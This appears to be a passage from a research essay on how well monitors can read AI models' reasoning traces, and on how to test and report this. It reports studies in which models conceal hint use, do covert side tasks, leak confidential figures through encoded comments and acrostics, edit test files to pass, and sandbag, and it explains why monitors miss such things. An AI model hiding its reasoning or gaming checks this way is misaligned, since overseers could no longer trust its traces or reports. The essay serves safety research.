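The models varied widely. GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning contained hint words in 93.0% of its 819 cases, but its answers never did. The hint in one prompt was that someone had got the answer, B, through unauthorised access to an answer key. GPT-OSS-120B repeated this in its reasoning and then answered only "B". DeepSeek-R1 told the user that it was relying on the hint. Hint words appeared in its reasoning but not in its answer in only 23.7% of the cases where it followed a hint.

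A one-letter answer leaves out everything else, so these omissions aren't necessarily concealment. But Young found a few traces in which a model planned what to leave out. In one, GPT-OSS-120B decided not to state that option D was false, "to avoid confusion".

Finding a keyword also doesn't show that the hint influenced the answer. The list includes ordinary words such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can turn up in reasoning unrelated to the hint, and they have many more chances to appear in a trace of several thousand tokens than in a short answer. About 6.5% of the outputs also hit a length limit, which may have cut off part of the answer. Because the study includes only cases in which the model followed the hint, it can't measure false alarms.

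Li and colleagues' answer-only rule would flag all 10,506 cases, including the 1,236 with no hint words anywhere. Reading the reasoning matters most when a monitor isn't given the suspect answer in advance.

### Nine tasks that defeat most readers

An off-the-shelf language model may not be the best tool for detecting the indirect signs in a trace. *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails* tested this on five tasks, including spotting sycophancy and predicting when a model is about to stop reasoning. Standard language-model monitors generalised poorly, but methods trained on labelled examples of each task could do well.

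*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* extends this work with nine tasks on which people and leading models often did no better than chance. No single method was best across the tasks, but a combination of all the methods beat the human reviewers on six of the seven tasks where the study compared the two.

Ivanova and colleagues describe the same nine tasks in more detail. They compare GPT-5.2 monitors with probes and with a simple classifier that uses only word frequencies in the trace, giving more weight to unusual words. The table shows how these methods performed on seven of the tasks when their training or tuning data differed from the test data.

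| What the reader has to judge | Probes | Word frequencies | GPT-5.2 monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will soon stop reasoning | Very good | Far better than GPT-5.2 | Below chance |
| Whether the model, told repeatedly that it is wrong, will use a command to delete itself | Two of three types best | Moderately above chance | Moderately above chance |
| How confident the model will say it is afterwards | Near chance or worse | Near chance or worse | Near chance |
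| Whether the user's opinion swayed it | Near chance | Smallest decline | Near chance |
| Whether a professor's opinion swayed it | 0.67 for the best type | 0.40 | 0.46 without examples |
| Whether its answer is unusual for that question | Near chance | 0.24 | Near chance |
| Whether its trace is unusually long for that question | One type level with GPT-5.2 | Weaker | Among the best |

The first task provides the clearest evidence of a signal that GPT-5.2 missed. Qwen3-32B often checks the same answer many times. The reader sees part of a trace and predicts whether the model will finish within the next 100 tokens. To label the test cases, Ivanova and colleagues let Qwen3-32B continue from each point 50 times and kept only the points where at least 45 continuations agreed. The model was about to finish in half of the test cases, but GPT-5.2 predicted that it would in 67% to 100% of all test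 cases, depending on the setup.

Probes also did very well at this, but their success doesn't show that the trace contained the signal, because activations can hold information that never appears in the text. The word-frequency classifier used only the text and still did much better than GPT-5.2, so the words must have contained a usable signal that GPT-5.2 didn't detect.

The comparison favours the trained methods because they learned this task from 46,160 labelled examples, while GPT-5.2 received a description and at most a handful of examples. The trained methods can also learn clues that work on only one kind of material. On the confidence task, they did best when the test resembled their training data, but scored near zero when trained on ethical dilemmas and tested on maths puzzles.

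Ivanova and colleagues looked for tasks that were hard for GPT-5.2, so these results don't mean that language models are generally poor monitors. Most of the tasks are artificial because monitors already do well on more realistic ones, and each task uses traces from only one model.

### When there is nothing to find

For some of the nine tasks, the trace may not contain the information a reader needs. When asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting, Qwen3-32B said yes 77% of the time and no 23% of the time. A reader of one trace can see which answer the model gave, but traces for both answers weigh loyalty against honesty and may not show which answer is rarer. Ivanova and colleagues don't know whether the signal is absent or just too subtle for the methods they tried. The failure of every available reader can't settle this, because a better one might succeed.

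Anwar and colleagues' bound implies that even an ideal reader gains nothing from a trace that carries no information about the target beyond what the prompt provides. An unfaithful trace is therefore useful to a monitor only if it tends to differ between runs with and without the target. The invented rule about carriers helps because the model wouldn't write "return 31" in an honest run.

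## How should monitorability be tested and reported?

A test of monitorability needs runs with and without the target behaviour, and the tester has to know which is which without relying on the traces. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a prototype of such a test. An AI agent carries out a software task and also has a secret side task, such as copying a line of text into a file. The monitor's prompt mentions only the main task, and the monitor estimates how likely it is that the agent was also doing something else. METR knows which runs had a side task and whether the agent completed it.

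### Rules for the test

Labels that don't depend on the trace are scarce for realistic misconduct. METR's *MALT* (2025) pointed out that without public datasets of such incidents, researchers could hardly measure their monitors' accuracy. METR released 10,919 labelled transcripts of agents at work, from 21 models and 403 tasks. A tester looking for a single behaviour can often check for it directly, for example by reading the shipping function.

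To find out what the trace contributes, the tester has to run the same monitor without it. When METR hid the reasoning of GPT-5 at high effort, monitors caught an average of 52% of its completed side tasks, compared with 80% when the reasoning was visible. Reporting only the 80% would have credited the traces with many catches that the monitors could make from the agent's actions. The traces of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made less difference, perhaps because METR had only summaries of them, or because monitors already caught that agent very often.

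METR also set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of innocent runs, which prevents a monitor from scoring well just by flagging many runs. It reported results for completed side tasks separately. An agent that refuses the side task produces no undetected successes, so a tester who counted only those would mistake the refusal for monitorability. One of the agents METR tested, o3-pro, refused several of the side tasks almost every time.

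A test report has to list what the monitor received, because labels for access conditions aren't reliable. OpenAI's action-only monitor doesn't receive the reasoning, but *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives its "action-only" monitor both the reasoning and the action. That may be a slip, but it would mislead a reader who compared the two sets of scores. The list should include any reference answer, since a single line giving the answer can decide the verdict. It should also give the monitor's version, instructions and threshold, and how much reasoning the monitor was allowed.

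Sensitivity and specificity should be reported separately. Suppose one monitor catches 90% of cheats and flags half of the honest runs, while another catches half of the cheats and flags 10% of the honest runs. Multiplying sensitivity by specificity gives 0.45 for both. OpenAI uses a combined score of this kind, and GPT-6 Astra scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on longer traces from the Impossible Coding Tasks. The score alone doesn't show that the difference came from false alarms on Sol. Some of Sol's traces described hacks that it had tried and then reversed, and the monitor flagged them even though the final work didn't count as cheating.

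Even a real rise in sensitivity may mean only that a model is worse at hiding what it does. In another of OpenAI's tests, Astra and Sol both covertly leaked the same confidential figures. The action-only monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics. OpenAI concluded that Astra was worse at hiding the violation but no less inclined to hide it.

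Having few positive cases is a further problem. OpenAI withholds a result for an outcome if there are fewer than three, which is a very low bar. With exactly three, sensitivity can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

Finally, a result from one monitor may not hold for others. Duzan and Cooper Stickland re-scored three of their four settings with two other models and two differently structured prompts, and also combined all five versions of the monitor. Their main monitor agreed with blind human labels on 88.3% of 120 cases (kappa 0.73). These checks require modest extra work because the traces already exist.

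### When the ranking depends on the reader

Suppose models A and B each rig the shipping function in 100 runs and write it honestly in 100 others. A small monitor and a large one read all 400 traces, with thresholds that let each of them flag 5% of each model's honest runs. They catch these shares of the rigged runs:

| | Small monitor | Large monitor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
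| Model B | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.65 |

A tester with only the small monitor would report that model A is more monitorable than model B, and a tester with only the large one would report the opposite. Averaging the two monitors' scores produces a tie, which helps neither tester. The results might differ because A writes plain English but leaves its plan out of three traces in ten, so the large monitor catches little more than the small one. B might nearly always write its plan down, but in a shorthand that the small monitor can't follow.

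The gap between the models is probably not due to chance. It is 0.20 with either monitor, and the 95% margin of error is about 0.14 for the small monitor and 0.11 for the large one. With only 20 rigged runs per model, the margins would be about 0.30 and 0.24, and the tester couldn't say which model was ahead.

The choice between A and B then comes down to what the developer can afford. If the large monitor reads a randomly chosen share *s* of the runs and the small one reads the rest, the share of cheats caught is

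A: 0.60 + 0.10*s*

B: 0.40 + 0.50*s*

The two are equal at *s* = 0.5. B's cheats are more likely to get caught only if the large monitor reads more than half of the runs.

How much the traces add to the code may also depend on the monitor. The large monitor might catch most of B's rigged functions from the code alone, while the small one gains far more from the traces on the same runs.

### How a steady score can hide a decline

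Monitors improve, and developers naturally report results with the best one they have. Suppose a developer publishes a score of 0.80 in January and 0.80 again in December, each time for its current model and current monitor. It looks as if nothing has changed. But the developer has kept the old monitor and the old traces, so it can fill in the other two combinations:

| | January's monitor | December's monitor |
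|---|---|---|
| January's traces | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| December's traces | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The old monitor scored 0.80 on the old traces and 0.65 on the new ones. The new monitor's score also fell, from 0.92 to 0.80, so the old monitor's difficulty with an unfamiliar style doesn't fully explain the decline. The new traces are harder to monitor, but the monitor improved enough to offset this. That may not happen again the following year, particularly if the new traces are leaving information out.

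Rerunning the old monitor takes little effort if it is still available. A company may withdraw or update a model that it offers only through its own service, so a model with downloadable weights is a safer choice. The developer also has to save the monitor's instructions and threshold, use the same tasks, and check specificity again, since the old monitor may start flagging honest runs when the style of the traces changes.

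OpenAI used the same monitor for both models when it compared Astra with Sol, but that monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, so it was reading traces from its own model in one of the two cases. It might interpret those traces more accurately or judge them more leniently. A second monitor from another developer would show whether the size of the drop depends on using Sol as the monitor.

### What a result allows people to conclude

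People can still cite a well-designed test as evidence for more than it showed. Li and colleagues want each claim about overseeing a model through its reasoning to come with a *licensing statement*, which sets out what the evidence supports. The statement defines the property claimed and its scope, identifies the material examined, and lists the links between the evidence and the claim. The researcher marks each link as tested and supported, tested and unsupported, or assumed.

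A conclusion is *licensed* if the evidence supports every link it needs. It is *conditionally licensed* if at least one of those links is an assumption and none is unsupported. If any link is unsupported, the conclusion is not licensed.

Their worked example is a university that wants to use DeepSeek-14B as a tutoring assistant but worries that the model will defer to false claims from authorities. The evidence comes from their own test with the Stanford professor.

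| Link | Status | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| From the model's computation to the trace | Tested, unsupported: most traces mention the professor, but the experiments couldn't confirm that the mentions match his influence | Not licensed: showing students the trace as an account of how the model reached its answer |
| From the trace to the answer | Assumed: nobody edited the traces to see whether the answers changed | Conditionally licensed: treating the answer as based on the stated reasoning |
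| From the trace and answer to the monitor's verdict | Tested, supported: 22 of 22 cases correct | Licensed: using the monitor to flag swayed answers in cases like these |

("Unsupported" includes inconclusive evidence, so it doesn't mean that the traces are unfaithful.)

The format makes clear that the university may use the monitor but may not tell students that the trace explains the answer. A single claim that the assistant's reasoning is "transparent" would have blurred that distinction.

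In the third row, the licence covers flagging swayed answers but gives no reason to think that the traces helped, because the answer-only rule does equally well. The full version of the statement mentions this rule and limits the conclusion to the cases tested. The short version refers only to "the baseline" and extends the conclusion to "cases like these". If a developer wants to claim that traces improve monitoring, the statement should include a separate link for that claim.

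### What developers would publish

A licensing statement covers one claim at a time. Davies and Bearman propose a standard set of disclosures for each major model, based on five conditions that they think monitoring depends on. They started from 21 possible disclosures and scored each for qualities such as how informative it would be and whether outsiders could verify it. Their framework, in its November 2026 version, asks for the following:

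| Condition | What the developer would publish |
|---|---|
| The model reasons in text, and has to for complex tasks | Access to raw traces and relevant details of the architecture, for qualified outsiders |
| People can read the traces | An average legibility score, broken down by type of task |
| The traces are faithful | Results from several tests, which look for invented justifications, text that plays no part in the reasoning, and hidden codes |
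| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The share of harmful behaviour that escapes it, and any important differences between the monitor tested and the one in use |
| Traces add something to actions | Monitor performance with actions only, traces only and both, for each type of threat and overall |

They call the gain in the last row "uplift", as Anwar and colleagues do for their ideal monitor. Here it means how much better a real monitor does with the trace than with actions alone.

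Davies and Bearman checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already disclose. They gave all three full marks for uplift and partial marks for everything else. A partial mark usually means the developer covered only one domain or method, published the result in a research paper, or gave a summary instead of the data. Each disclosure therefore has a precedent, but the developers' figures are hard to compare because their tasks, metrics and definitions differ.

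The framework wouldn't fix that by itself. It specifies what to report but leaves the choice of test to the developer, so that better tests can replace old ones and nobody can train a model to beat a fixed benchmark. These are good reasons, but the same freedom would allow the steady 0.80 in the invented example. Two of the other disclosures might reveal the decline, since legibility or faithfulness could fall while detection stayed steady. Having every developer run one fixed reference monitor alongside its own would be a more direct remedy.

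The third condition also seems too strict. Davies and Bearman treat every condition as necessary, but monitors can catch misconduct from traces that misrepresent the reason for it. A poor faithfulness score warns that a trace may be missing something, but detection results are needed to measure how much this harms monitoring.

Disclosure also does not guarantee that anyone will act on it. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI reported Astra's decline in monitorability, drew a lot of criticism for it, and released the model anyway.

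### Faults in the released tests

OpenAI has released part of its monitorability benchmark and encouraged other developers to use it. Researchers who tried the released tests in 2026 welcomed them but described problems with all three kinds of target.

Tests of whether a hint influences a model's answer can lose most of their questions to filtering. One benchmark keeps a question only if the hint clearly changes how often the model gives the hinted answer. In tests of three DeepSeek models on three sets of maths and science questions, between 3% and 24% of the questions passed this filter on average. For one model on a set of 500 maths problems, only 4 problems passed every time the data were resampled, and 461 never passed. Different questions pass for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may be based on largely different questions.

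Tests of process need experts to list every valid solution in advance. If a model finds a new one and describes it perfectly, the monitor won't recognise it and the test records a miss.

The most surprising fault was that honest programs could pass the Impossible Coding Tasks, an outcome test. The benchmark sets a limit on length or running time several times lower than that of a known solution. Any run that passes all the tests counts as cheating, on the assumption that no honest program can meet the limit. But the known solutions were often far from the shortest possible. One was 1,317 characters long, which produced a limit of 96, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program within that limit.

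In the version with a time limit and an explicit ban on editing the tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed all the tests in 14 of 125 runs, each time with a genuine solution. A monitor that correctly flagged none of these runs would have had a sensitivity of zero.

Length limits can also be too tight. Given a limit of 20 characters, the model treated it as a typo, raised it to 2,000 in the test file and wrote an ordinary solution. The researchers leaned towards calling this cheating but thought it debatable. On the tasks with a length limit, the monitor's score rose by about 17 percentage points when they counted only hacks with no reasonable excuse.

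These runs came from a single model and were sorted by hand by one person, so the error rates may be quite different elsewhere. The problem could well get worse with stronger models, which are more likely to find a short solution. It also shows that labels taken from outside the trace still need to be checked.

### Do only outcomes matter?

The same researchers argue that even after repairs, only the outcome tests would measure how useful monitoring is for catching misbehaviour. In their view, a test of influence measures how well a model's reasoning trace shows what affected its answer, and a test of process measures how well the trace spells out the model's steps. A model's traces could do both on exam questions and still omit any mention of a rigged test.

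A good score on hints is weak evidence about sabotage, but a set of tests that doesn't check what influenced the model's answers would miss misconduct that consists entirely of the reason for an action. Bürger and colleagues note that an answer can be harmless even when the model's reason for giving it is worrying. For example, a purchasing model might recommend a perfectly good carrier because the carrier belongs to the company that built the model. Inspecting the recommendation would reveal nothing wrong. Sandbagging is a similar case.

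The other tests also have a practical advantage. An outcome test needs examples of misbehaviour, and a well-behaved model produces few. Testers then have to rely on those few cases or instruct the model to misbehave, which can put telltale instructions into the trace. Hints and physics problems can provide more cases without scripted misconduct, and they can reveal that a model no longer writes down things it used to. Process tests are probably the least informative about misconduct, but they're useful for tracking such changes.

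Claims about catching misconduct that shows up in the output should rest mainly on outcome tests, while claims about misconduct that doesn't show up there need influence tests. Because neither result can substitute for the other, there is reason to publish them separately.

### The case for one number

This is a lot of work. Three models, four monitors, three access conditions and ten targets make 360 combinations. With 200 runs for each model and target, the models would produce 6,000 runs. Each monitor would read every run under each access condition, which makes 72,000 readings. Long transcripts make the reading expensive, as METR found when it examined the Hugging Face hack. Each new monitor adds another set of readings, and until somebody pays for them, the published results describe monitors that developers may no longer use.

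Outsiders may not be able to fill in the grid, however much they spend. For example, at OpenAI's request, METR used only OpenAI's models to monitor the GPT-5 runs that included visible reasoning.

Decision-makers want something simpler. The Frontier Model Forum calls for standard evaluations that give "a concrete score" for a model's transparency, and wants developers to use such scores when they choose algorithms, data and architectures. This is reasonable, because a team deciding whether to keep a change to its training method can't weigh 360 results every time, and a regulator can't enforce a minimum without specifying what it applies to. A single score is also better than a full table of results if nobody would read the table.

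A single monitorability score still works well for tracking one model through training, as long as the monitor, access condition and target stay fixed. It can also serve as a condition for release if it comes from the monitor the developer will use and covers the behaviour the developer is worried about.

When a model is tested on several targets, the lowest score is a better summary than the average. A model could score 0.90 on nine targets and 0.10 on reward hacking and still average 0.82. Readers can't use the lowest score to rank models from developers who used different monitors, or to conclude that a model's traces are monitorable in general.

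The developer will eventually have to replace the fixed monitor, if only because it has become too weak to follow the traces. The developer can then run both monitors once on the same traces and publish the two scores side by side, much as statisticians link an old price index to a new one. This links the old and new scores only approximately. In the invented comparison of A and B, switching from the small monitor to the large one adds 0.10 to one model's score and 0.50 to the other's, so no single correction would convert old scores into new ones.
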